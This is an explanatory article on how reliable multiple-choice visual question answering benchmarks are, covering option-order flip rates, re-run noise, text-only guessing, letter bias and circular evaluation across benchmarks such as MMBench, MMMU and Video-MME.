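# How reliable are multiple-choice visual question answering benchmarks? Option order, image grounding and reproducibility

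## What a multiple-choice visual question answering score is meant to show

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. In the multiple-choice form, the answerer picks one answer from a short list. Researchers collect such questions into benchmarks, which are fixed test sets with known answers, and use them to compare vision-language models. These AI models take text and images (or frames from a video) as input and produce text. A model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. Readers tend to treat this score as a measure of how well the model understands images, though it also depends on the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, clues in the text and the settings of the run.

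Seven benchmarks recur in research on the problem:

- *MMBench*, by Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), covers twenty skills of perception and reasoning, from locating an object to judging a social relation, in 3,217 questions.
- *MMMU*, by Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), tests college-level knowledge and reasoning in 30 subjects, with about 11,500 problems from exams, quizzes and textbooks.
- *MMMU-Pro*, by Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), is a harder selection of 1,730 MMMU questions with up to ten options each, plus a second version in which the question itself appears inside a screenshot or photo.
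- MMStar, from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), gathers 1,500 questions from older benchmarks that human reviewers chose because answering them requires the image.
- *A-OKVQA*, by Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), tests commonsense and world knowledge about everyday photographs, with about 25,000 questions.
- V\*Bench, from *V\** (2023), tests the search for small details in 191 large, crowded images, such as an object's colour or the relative position of two objects.
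- *Video-MME*, by Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024), tests the understanding of 900 videos, from 11 seconds to an hour long, with 2,700 questions.

Much of this kind of material is easy for current models. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro, and average accuracy exceeded 90% on nearly half of the questions. Model rankings therefore depend mostly on the remaining questions, and a quirk of format that changes a few per cent of answers can put one model above another.

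### How the image reaches the model

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, with each list describing a small part of the picture. A projector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image together with the text and generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

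According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, forming a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 × 56 pixels. A small road sign may therefore share a token with the wall behind it. Other models compress less, or differently. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that in Qwen3-VL the number of visual tokens varies with the size of the image, and a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. A video is input as a selection of still frames.

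In the Qwen2.5-VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted image patches sit in the language model's context like any other token. The language model can use them or ignore them. It has learned from a great deal of text which answers tend to go with which questions, and nothing in this design stops it from producing a plausible answer letter from the words alone.

### The parts of an item

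A benchmark consists of items. Liu and colleagues define an MMBench item as a question, a set of two to four answer options, an image and the correct answer. Before a model can answer, software has to turn the item into a prompt. It adds a label such as A or 1 before each option, punctuation after the label, a separator between options, and usually an instruction to reply with only a label.

Here is an invented item:

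> **Image:** A man stands at a bus stop in the rain. He holds an umbrella over his head and has a folded newspaper under one arm.
>
> **Question:** What is the man holding over his head?
>
> A. A suitcase
> B. An umbrella
> C. A newspaper
> D. A guitar
>
> Answer with the letter of the correct option only.
>
> **Answer key:** An umbrella (B in this order)

The suitcase, the newspaper and the guitar are distractors, the standard term for wrong options. The key is the umbrella itself, not the letter B. The software happened to place the umbrella at B, and another shuffle could move it to A, C or D.

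### From a letter to a mark

Without options, a program that looks for an exact match with the reference answer can mark a correct reply wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that loses the mark for "bicycle" because the reference answer is "bike". Human judges could recognise that the two words mean the same thing, but Liu and colleagues object that a different group of judges may not reproduce the result, and that hiring people after every experiment is expensive. A list of options removes most of the difficulty. Only a handful of replies are valid, so a program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key at almost no cost, and nobody has to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. Schwenk and colleagues wanted "a simple, clean accuracy score" for A-OKVQA, though they also kept a version without options because they thought it was closer to real use.

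Multiple choice is also common in benchmarks that don't involve images. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for part of their items and 18.5% for all of them.

In the simplest case the reply is "B", the key is B, and the item scores 1; any other letter scores 0. Accuracy is the average over all items. Fu and colleagues mark Video-MME this way, with a prompt that asks for the letter alone and a program that matches the output against the key. Models do not always comply, and benchmark makers handle stray replies differently:

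- For MMMU, Yue and colleagues search longer replies for a conclusion using fixed text patterns. If they find no valid answer to a multiple-choice item, they pick an option at random, so an unreadable reply still earns a quarter of a mark on average when there are four options.
- For MMBench, Liu and colleagues first search for a letter and, if that fails, ask GPT-4 which option the reply matches. On a sample of about 420 difficult replies, GPT-4 agreed with human volunteers 91.5% of the time.
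- For V\*Bench, the researchers had most open models produce no letter at all. They computed how probable each model considered each option and took the most probable one as its answer.

These choices can greatly affect a score. In the MMBench study, an early model, VisualGLM-6B, gave a readable letter in only 64.8% of its replies. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 63.1% once GPT-4 interpreted the rest, though its ability to understand images had not changed. Scoring without a judge model is therefore reliable only for models that follow the instruction to answer with a letter.

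### Chance accuracy

A model that picks at random among *n* options is right with probability 1/*n*. A score therefore means little until one knows *n*. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses at random on the others. Its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

Solving for *k* shows how much knowledge lies behind the same score of 60% on tests of different kinds:

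| Options per item | Chance accuracy | Share of items known, if the score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 56% |

When items have different numbers of options, chance accuracy is the average of 1/*n* over the items, where *n* is the number of options for each item. On MMMU-Pro it is 12.8% rather than 10%, because some items have fewer than ten options. On V\*Bench it is about 36%, because all 76 items on spatial relations have two options, while most of the 115 on attributes have four. On the MMMU validation set it is only 22.1%, because some questions have no options and random choice scores zero on them.

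Like random choice, always choosing the most frequent option within each subject ignores the question, and it scores 26.8% on that same part of MMMU. In Video-MME, the correct answers are spread almost evenly across the four letters, and a model that always answered "B" would score 27.2%.

The know-or-guess formula is also too simple for real models, which often rule out some distractors and hesitate between the rest. Yue and colleagues gave GPT-4o the MMMU-Pro questions with their original options, usually four, and it scored 64.7%. The formula then predicts about 59% on the ten-option version, but the model scored 54.0%. Besides lowering the odds of a lucky guess, some of the extra distractors must have drawn the model away from answers it would otherwise have got right.

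### Three faults that a correct answer can hide

Suppose a model correctly answers "B" to the umbrella item. The model could still have any of three faults. It might choose the newspaper if that option were listed before the umbrella. It might still choose the umbrella if the photograph were removed. And it might give a different answer if the identical prompt were run again, because many systems choose their words partly at random and graphics processors can produce tiny numerical differences between runs.

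A model can have any one of these faults without the others, as three hypothetical models illustrate. Each is given the item above and can be marked correct.

| Model | How it chooses | Options reordered | Image removed | Identical re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The half-reader | Keeps the options that it can see in the photo, then takes whichever comes first | Switches to the newspaper if that comes before the umbrella | Wrong: every option remains possible, so it takes the suitcase | Same answer |
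| The text guesser | Takes whatever people most often hold over their heads | Same answer | Still right | Same answer |
| The noisy reader | Reads the photo correctly, but draws its reply at random: umbrella nine times in ten, newspaper once | Varies, but no more than on a re-run | Falls to chance | Varies |

A noisy model can give different answers to the same prompt. Anyone who reorders the options and compares two replies will therefore sometimes see a change and may wrongly attribute it to the order. Only repeating the identical prompt shows that the answer can change when the order stays the same.

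Real models can also give exactly reproducible output and still be sensitive to option order. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 500 questions from each of three video benchmarks, including Video-MME, with every question in ten different option orders. The flip rate, the share of items on which the chosen content changed at least once across the ten orders, was above 40% for every model on every benchmark. This includes InternVL2.5-8B, which reproduced its earlier output exactly in all 5,930 passes when it was re-run.

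Real models can also guess many answers from the text alone. When Yuan and colleagues gave five recent models the MMMU questions without the images, their average accuracy, called blind accuracy, was 51.2%, more than twice that of random choice. This figure doesn't measure whether the models would choose the same answers if the options were reordered.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests have long distinguished reliability from validity, and the distinction applies directly to benchmarks. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when only irrelevant things change, such as the order of the options or when the test is run. It is valid if the result reflects what it claims to measure, which here is visual understanding. Bean and colleagues define construct validity, the form that concerns abstract abilities, as the degree to which a benchmark score provides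 evidence for claims about its target. They separate the phenomenon (say, visual reasoning), the task (choosing one of four options), the metric (accuracy) and the claim that people base on them, and a mismatch between any of these and the next can make the claim fail.

The model that guesses from the text alone is perfectly reliable, but its score is no evidence about vision. The model with noisy answers does use the image, but a single run is an uncertain guide to how well. Reliability and image use therefore need to be tested separately.

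A benchmark score can be reliable even when the individual answers are not. If ten answers out of a hundred change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right, the score stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. Zhu and colleagues found something similar. Across the ten orders, 54.0% of items flipped at least once, but no model's score on any benchmark moved by more than 5.8 points. That may be tolerable for someone who wants only a rough average, but it is more serious for anyone who wants to know which questions a model can answer, or who is comparing two models a point or two apart.

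Researchers often leave both qualities unexamined. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

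It makes sense for anyone running or judging such a benchmark to begin by repeating one run under identical settings. The rate at which answers change between the two runs, called the re-run floor, is the baseline for every later flip rate. The order of the options can be tested next, because reordering needs no new data and the result affects how to score everything else. The labels, punctuation and wording of the prompt follow for the same reason. Once the text is settled, a run without images shows how much of the score a model can achieve from the text alone, and the evaluator can then find and remove the items responsible. Changing the image rather than removing it tests whether the answers follow what it shows. Asking the same questions without options shows how much the options were helping. A full set of repeated runs belongs at the end, under the final settings, because it shows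 whether a gap between two models is larger than the noise.

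## Checking whether answers change when the options are reordered

An order check gives a model each item several times, with the same options in different positions, and counts how often the model's choice changes. It requires no answer key and only a few more passes over the benchmark.

### The procedure

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, built a detailed version of this check, Facet-Probe, and applied it to 18 models. For the order of options, the steps are roughly these:

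1. Pick the items, and drop any whose meaning depends on the order. "Both A and C" becomes a different answer when the options move.
2. For each item, draw *K* orderings at random without repeats. Four options allow 4! = 24 orderings, three allow six and two allow only two. Facet-Probe uses *K* = 6. If an item has fewer than six orderings, it uses all of them and repeats some.
3. Save the orderings before the first run and use the same ones for every model.
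4. Run each ordering without touching the image, the wording, the labels or the settings. The first option is always A, and only the contents move.
5. Translate each letter back into the content that stood beside it in that ordering.
6. Count the item as flipped if the model chose more than one content, and divide the number of flipped items by the number of items.

It is safer to count replies without a readable choice separately. Replacing them with a random option, as MMMU's scoring does, would record changes in answers that the model didn't make.

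Step 5 is easy to get wrong, because the letters move along with the options. Take the item about the man with the umbrella, in three orderings, and three hypothetical models:

| Model | Suitcase, umbrella, newspaper, guitar | Newspaper, guitar, umbrella, suitcase | Umbrella, suitcase, guitar, newspaper | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the photo correctly | B (umbrella) | C (umbrella) | A (umbrella) | No |
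| Always answers A | A (suitcase) | A (newspaper) | A (umbrella) | Yes |
| Takes the first object it can see in the photo | B (umbrella) | A (newspaper) | A (umbrella) | Yes |

Comparing the answer letters before and after reordering would make the model that reads the photo look unstable and the model that always answers A look perfectly stable, when the opposite is true.

Written out, with *y*(*i*, *k*) for the content that the model chooses on item *i* under ordering *k*, and *N* for the number of items:

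flip(*i*) = 1 if *y*(*i*, 1), …, *y*(*i*, *K*) are not all the same, and 0 otherwise

flip rate = [flip(1) + … + flip(*N*)] / *N*

Researchers call this an any-flip measure, since a single deviating answer is enough to mark the item.

### Why the number of orderings matters

An extra ordering can reveal a new flip but can never undo one, so the flip rate can only rise with *K*. Suppose that a model gives its usual answer to an item 95% of the time and the same alternative 5% of the time, at random and regardless of the order. The item escapes a flip only if all *K* answers are the usual one or all *K* are the alternative. With *p* = 0.05, the probability of a flip is therefore

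1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* − *p*^*K*.

| Runs per item (*K*) | Items that flip |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 26.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 24 | 70.8% |

Every row of the table uses the same model. A flip rate is hard to interpret without *K*, the number of orderings tested, and flip rates with different *K* are not comparable. The ten orderings that Zhu and colleagues used on video questions would reveal more flips than Facet-Probe's six in the same model. When Paruchuri and colleagues varied *K* on a set of medical questions, three orderings revealed most, but not all, of the flips that six did. For items with four or more options, six orderings are only a sample, so the measured flip rate is a lower bound on the rate across all possible orderings.

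Accuracy also limits the flip rate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) points out that every flipped item contains at least one wrong answer. If *A* is the average accuracy on *N* items over all *K* orderings, there are *NK*(1 − *A*) wrong answers in total, so the flip rate cannot exceed *K*(1 − *A*). A model that is right 98% of the time over six orderings can flip on at most 12% of items. A low flip rate on an easy benchmark is therefore partly a result of high accuracy, and flip rates are most informative on items that the model sometimes gets wrong.

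By the same reasoning, accuracy under any two of the tested orderings can differ by no more than the flip rate. It can differ by far less when answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong, so comparing accuracy before and after a shuffle is a poor substitute for counting flips. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of questions with images, one random shuffle moved accuracy by 0.33 percentage points and left the ranking of the models unchanged. This is decent evidence that option order did not create the gaps between models in that study, but no evidence that the individual answers stayed the same.

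### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

Researchers usually try to suppress variation between identical runs by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0. The model then always takes the most probable token. Answers from commercial services can still vary, so Paruchuri and colleagues measured the variation instead of assuming it away. They ran the original ordering six times, computed a flip rate over the six identical runs, and subtracted it:

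excess due to order = flip rate over *K* orderings − flip rate over *K* identical runs

The re-run floor and the flip rate need to be computed with the same *K*. In the example above, two identical runs would give a re-run floor of 9.5%, while six orderings would give a flip rate of 26.5%. The 17-point difference would look like an order effect even though the model's answers don't depend on option order.

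The control covered two Google models, Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3, at temperature 0, and some of their answers changed even when nothing was reordered. On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with up to ten options per question, subtracting the control's flip rate left between 51% and 75% of the original rate, so a quarter to a half of it would have appeared without any reordering. In a test that reordered several medical images instead of the options, Gemini-Flash flipped on 14% of items when the images were reordered and on 10% when nothing changed.

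Subtracting the noise floor from the observed flip rate gives only an estimate of the effect of option order. Some items would flip from either noise or reordering, and the any-flip measure counts them once. If noise alone would flip 20% of items and order alone would flip an independent 20%, the observed rate is 36% and the subtraction gives 16%. The difference can be negative when the noise is large. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, the average excess for option order fell from about 5 points to about 2 for both Gemini models, because the noise floor had moved closer to the flip rate.

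The larger limitation is coverage, because the researchers reported only the eight of twelve planned comparisons that they had verified, all on models from one company. The only verified comparisons for option order use MMLU-Pro, which has no images. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, adds a little evidence. It includes repeated runs in an unchanged order on one small dataset, and reordering affected Grok 4 more than sampling randomness did. Anyone testing a different model still has to measure its floor.

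### What Facet-Probe found

Facet-Probe tests five kinds of reordering: answer options, text passages, retrieved documents, images in a set, and mixed sequences of text and images. It ran more than 400,000 trials on 12 datasets with 18 models available in May 2026, six commercial and twelve with openly available weights. Every model changed some of its answers when the order changed. Averaged over the models, the flip rate at *K* = 6 was 36% for option order and ranged from 24% to 50% across the five kinds. The widely quoted figure of 13.4% for the best model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, is an average over all five kinds.

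For option order alone, the models differ by a factor of almost nine:

| Model | Flip rate for option order (*K* = 6) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 0.09 |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 0.27 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 0.79 |

These flip rates come from vision-language models answering text-only questions. Facet-Probe uses three datasets to test option order, and only MathVision, a collection of mathematics problems with figures, contains images. The averages in the table exclude MathVision and cover only MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA.

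More capable models flip less. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between ability and the average flip rate was about −0.95, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Paruchuri and colleagues claim this only for their sample, because models from one family resemble each other and because both numbers were calculated from the same replies. The cap that accuracy puts on flips must contribute to the correlation, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Ok and colleagues found the same correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy in 41 text models on 12 benchmarks, and it persisted where the cap had no effect. Size helps only up to a point. In the InternVL3.5 family, the average flip rate over four kinds of reordering fell from 0.37 at 4 billion parameters to 0.32 at 14 billion, and was 0.33 at 38 billion.

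The ability scores come from an item-response model, a type of statistical model that testing organisations use to place candidates and questions on one scale. For each reply, it expresses the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the probability of success divided by that of failure) as

α × (θ − β − δ − γ).

Here θ is the ability of the vision-language model, β is the difficulty of the item, and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. δ is a shift shared by all items in a dataset under a given ordering, and γ is a shift specific to one item under one ordering. The spread of γ measures how much reordering affects individual items. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it matched the model's most common answer to that item when studying order, or the answer key when estimating ability.

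The spread of γ was smallest for option order, 1.7 times as large for the order of images, and 3 times as large for mixed sequences. The average size of δ for option order was close to zero (0.003), but the models could still have had favourite positions. Ordering number 3 is a different random arrangement for each item, so a preference for option A largely averages out of δ.

### Flip rates on questions with images

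On MathVision, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 29% of items when the options were reordered, and Gemini-Flash 3 did so on 35%. These rates are at least twice the same models' rates on the text questions. Part of the difference may come from harder questions rather than from the figures, and the samples were small, with at most 100 items. In Paruchuri and colleagues' data, the uncertainty around such a rate was about 8 percentage points either way with 150 items and 12 to 15 points with 50. There is also no verified measure of how often the models' answers would change if the same questions were re-run without reordering the options.

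Zhang (2026) reports broader figures for images in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*. Zhang compared each model's answers when the options were listed in their original order and in reverse. The most probable letter counted as the answer and the model generated no text, so sampling randomness could not affect the results. Reversing the options changed between 30% and 45% of answers on MMMU in four Qwen models. On the other datasets, it changed between 3.5% of answers, for a 7-billion-parameter model identifying cat and dog breeds, and 36%, for a 2-billion-parameter model classifying satellite images.

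Zhang used only two orderings, so these rates are lower than six orderings would have given, and the MMMU result is high for *K* = 2. But the models are small by current standards, and the experiment limited each image to about 448 × 448 pixels, which can erase details needed to answer a question.

The satellite image items all list the same ten land types in the same order, with annual crop first. This makes it impossible to distinguish a model that chooses the first option too often from one that often mistakes other land types for annual crop. Reversing the list for every item moves each land type to another fixed position, so the effects of position and content still can't be separated. Shuffling the options separately for each item avoids this problem.

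In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on MMMU, MMBench and CVQA, a benchmark of questions from many cultures and languages. They changed the order of the options and, separately, whether the image or the text came first in the prompt. Both changes affected the models' predictions. They also examined whether remedies developed for text work for visual questions. According to Zhang, these remedies do not transfer cleanly.

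The image is best kept in one place during an option-order check, because moving it can also change a model's answers, which would mix the two effects. *Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* (2026) gives examples in which one model's predictions differ drastically depending on whether the image comes before, within or after the text. The paper attributes this order preference largely to training data, where images mostly come first.

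### Which items flip

Reordering mostly changes answers when the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between these probabilities for a text model under the original order. When they compared a random item whose answer changed after reordering with a random item whose answer did not, the one that changed had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The pattern held even among items the model got wrong under every ordering, so it does not merely reflect accuracy.

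This also explains why answers are less stable when there are more options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), a study of text models, increased the number of options from 2 to 20. Even with a method designed to cancel position effects, the flip rate rose from under 1% to over 10%, because the models became less certain as options were added. MMMU-Pro's ten-option questions would probably flip more often than the same questions with four options, all else being equal.

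Bias toward one letter can cause flips, but a model can flip often with almost no such bias on average. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama text model flipped on about the same share of items when it answered directly (54.7%) as when it reasoned first (53.3%). The spread in its accuracy across positions of the correct answer fell from 5.6 to 0.8 when it reasoned first, so its average letter bias had nearly disappeared.

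Asking a model how sure it is may be a poor substitute for a reordering test. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models for their confidence on medical questions and changed the order of the evidence. Stated confidence understated the flip rate in all seven, by 9 to 62 percentage points.

### Attempts to make the answers steadier

Facet-Probe tests several remedies on the two Gemini models. The most promising was a prompt to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On medical text questions, it cut Gemini-Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18%, but Gemini-Flash's rose from 26% to 30%. On MathVision, neither model's rate changed. Adding a step that reconciled several passes raised Gemini-Pro's rate on the medical questions back to 29%. Across five models, a short warning that order should not matter raised the flip rate by an average of 2 points.

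Raising Gemini-Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens reduced flips only on hard questions. Flips fell from 41% to 28% on the medical questions but stayed near 11% on MMLU-Pro, where the model was already right about 93% of the time.

A policy that needs fewer runs is to ask each question twice, with the options in a different order, and set aside the items on which the answers disagree. It kept about 80% of items, and accuracy on those was 64.8%, against 62.9% for a single pass over all items. This is useful for someone deploying a model, who can send the disputed items to a person. It is less suitable for a benchmark, because dropping the difficult items inflates the score. It also missed between a fifth and a half of the items whose answers changed across six orderings. Taking the majority answer over three orderings also reached 64.8%, without dropping any items. Methods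 of this kind, including circular evaluation, which requires a correct answer under every rotation of the options, change how the benchmark is scored without changing the model.

### Worst-case orderings

Much of the early alarm about option order came from a different experiment. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, searched through the orderings of each item until the model gave a wrong answer. An item counted as correct only if no ordering could make the model fail. The drops were severe:

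| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | Accuracy under the worst ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | A-OKVQA | 83.3% | 47.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | MMBench | 72.3% | 58.4% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | A-OKVQA | 77.9% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | A-OKVQA | 52.9% | 0.1% |

More than half of the 48 experiments on vision-language models ended below chance accuracy, which Zong and colleagues put at 25% for four options. That comparison is too harsh, because the proper baseline for this test is close to zero. A model that guesses at random each time has a 25% chance of being right once but almost no chance of being right under all 24 orderings, and a model that always answers A is certain to fail.

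The search tests whether someone who controls the order can make a model fail. Random orderings show how often the answer depends on the order when nobody chose it with the model in mind, as in an ordinary benchmark. The two results can differ widely. On the text benchmark MMLU, Llama2-13B scored 52.2% in the original order and 18.3% in the worst case. When Zong and colleagues took its most frequent answer over all orderings, it scored 48.5%. On most of the items that the search had turned from right to wrong, then, the model still chose the right answer more often than any other.

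Zong and colleagues also argue that a preference for certain positions cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Always placing the correct answer at A, or always at B, C or D, lowered the text models' accuracy much less than searching for the worst option order did. The argument is suggestive but incomplete, because the search can put the correct answer in the model's least favoured position and the strongest distractor in its most favoured one at the same time. A model whose only flaw is a fixed preference for certain positions could therefore fail that test.

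### What a flip says about the use of the image

If a model's answer changes more often when the options are reordered than when the identical prompt is repeated, option order is affecting an answer that should depend only on the question and the image. The fault may lie with the model or with the item, since a careful reader could also waver between two defensible options. Items whose answers change with the order in many strong models are therefore worth checking by hand.

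Frequent answer changes after shuffling do not prove that a model ignored the image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the options in tests on breast X-rays changed between 40% and 99% of answers, mostly from one wrong answer to another. The paper takes this as a sign that the models' choices depended on the arrangement of the options rather than on evidence in the image. The models may well have made little use of the X-rays, but the changes alone cannot establish it. A model could use an X-ray to rule out the two extreme grades, then choose inconsistently between the middle two, and its answers would still change often. The 99% figure came from a Qwen model on one task. More than half of all its answers there went to a "none of the above" or filler option that the shuffle had newly introduced, so the changes reflect a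 new option as well as a new order.

A stable answer also doesn't show that the model used the image, since the text guesser in the umbrella example gives the same answer in every order. Stable answers can also be wrong. Ok and colleagues found that combining each ordering with its reverse lowered the flip rate partly by making the model choose the same wrong option consistently. A flip rate is therefore best reported with accuracy, *K* and the re-run floor.

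## Scoring so that option order matters less

If a model's answers change with the order of the options, an evaluator can choose a scoring method that reduces the effect. The methods range from shuffling the options once, which requires no extra runs, to running every item several times. They correct for different causes, so it helps to know first why the model favours some options.

### Why models favour some options

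In an ordinary prompt, the letter A always labels the first option. A model that answers "A" too often may be biased toward the first position or toward the letter A wherever it appears. It may also pick the right option but output the wrong letter. Researchers call matching an option's content to its letter "symbol binding."

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied the two preferences in 20 text models. Moving every correct answer to A raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2%. To separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, they first shuffled the letters, so that B could label the first option, and then removed them. They measured bias as the standard deviation of four accuracies, one each for the items whose correct answer was A,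 B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the bias was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. The letter mattered more than the position in most of the models, but there were exceptions. Removing the letters raised the bias of Llama-2-13B from 7.5 to 9.6 points.

Vision-language models show a similar mixture. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, built 63,894 items from six photo collections of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars, food and wild species. Each item asks which of four descriptions matches the image. The distractors describe unrelated things on easy items, members of the same category on medium items and close lookalikes on hard ones. They ran the items with the labels in the usual order and again with the labels running D, C, B, A. These are the accuracies on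 the bird items, with the species names left out of the options:

| Model | Easy (ABCD / DCBA) | Medium (ABCD / DCBA) | Hard (ABCD / DCBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 100% / 100% | 98.7% / 99.1% | 62.2% / 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 88.6% | 61.8% / 46.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 100% / 94.7% | 91.8% / 82.8% | 37.5% / 34.7% |

On the hard bird items, LLaVA chose the letter A almost three times as often as A was correct, whether A came first or last, which shows a preference for the letter itself. Reversing the labels lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 points because its accuracy was already close to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose D too often when D came first, which suggests that position and letter both mattered.

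The same Qwen model's accuracy on easy dog items fell from 100% to 70.3% when the labels ran backwards. It probably recognised the right description but gave the wrong letter, since it is unlikely to have confused a dog with a vehicle or a dish of food.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the binding step inside two small text models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations at different points in the prompt. The classifiers could identify the position of the winning option just after the last option, but could identify its letter only shortly before the answer. When they reassigned the letters without moving the options, the early signal still matched the content and the late signal matched the new letter. This supports a two-stage account in which the model first settles on an option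 and then finds its letter.

The evidence for the first stage is weaker than for the second. Editing the activations just after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, while editing them at the final token before the answer had a large effect. Wong and colleagues therefore did not show that the early signal, though present, controlled the output. They also tested only text tasks (copying a colour and answering school science questions) and did not measure how often binding fails. Vision-language models answer through a language model, so the account may well apply to them, but this is untested.

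### Shuffling once and balancing the key

If the correct answer is at C too often in a benchmark, a model that tends to choose C gains an unearned advantage. Shuffling the options separately for each item removes this advantage on average and requires no extra model runs. A fixed random seed, saved with the results, gives every model the same option orders.

Balancing the key means placing the correct answer at each letter equally often. A model that always answers A then scores exactly 25% on four-option items, and uneven letter choices suggest that a model favors certain letters. On samples of 1,000 balanced items, Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

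Neither method changes the model's preferences or makes its individual answers more stable. Averaged over four runs, each with every correct answer at a single letter, LLaMA-30B's accuracy is 53.4%, almost the same as its original score. A balanced key gives a fair average, but that average still combines 68% accuracy at one letter with 41% at another. Each item also appears in only one order, so which items the model gets right still depends on the order each happened to receive.

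### Circular evaluation

Liu and colleagues introduced circular evaluation with MMBench. The software moves the options round by one place at a time, asks the item once for each rotation, and gives a mark only if every answer is correct. The umbrella item has four rotations. The last column follows the half-reader, which picks the first listed object it can see in the photo:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Correct letter | Model's choice |
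|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suitcase | Umbrella | Newspaper | Guitar | B | B (umbrella) |
| 2 | Umbrella | Newspaper | Guitar | Suitcase | A | A (umbrella) |
| 3 | Newspaper | Guitar | Suitcase | Umbrella | D | A (newspaper) |
| 4 | Guitar | Suitcase | Umbrella | Newspaper | C | C (umbrella) |

The model is right in three passes out of four and gets no mark. The software can stop after the third pass, since a fourth answer can't change the result.

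Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the items and guesses afresh on the rest in every pass. With *n* options, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) × (1/*n*)^*n*.

A model that knows 60% of four-option items and guesses on the rest scores 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70% in a single pass. Under circular evaluation it scores 0.6 + 0.4/256, or about 60.2%, which is very close to the share it knows. A model that always answers A drops from 25% to 0. Stopping at the first wrong answer also saves money, because the model that knows 60% then needs four passes on the items it knows but only about 1.3 on the others, or 2.9 on average.

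Guessing remains a problem when there are few options. With two, a guesser still passes a quarter of the time. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, uses circular evaluation for its multiple-choice questions but asks yes/no questions only once. Chance accuracy is therefore 50% on the yes/no questions and close to zero on the multiple-choice questions, so it makes sense to report them separately.

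On the public part of MMBench, circular evaluation lowered every model's score and changed who came first:

| Model | One pass | Circular evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 85.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7% | 62.5% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% |

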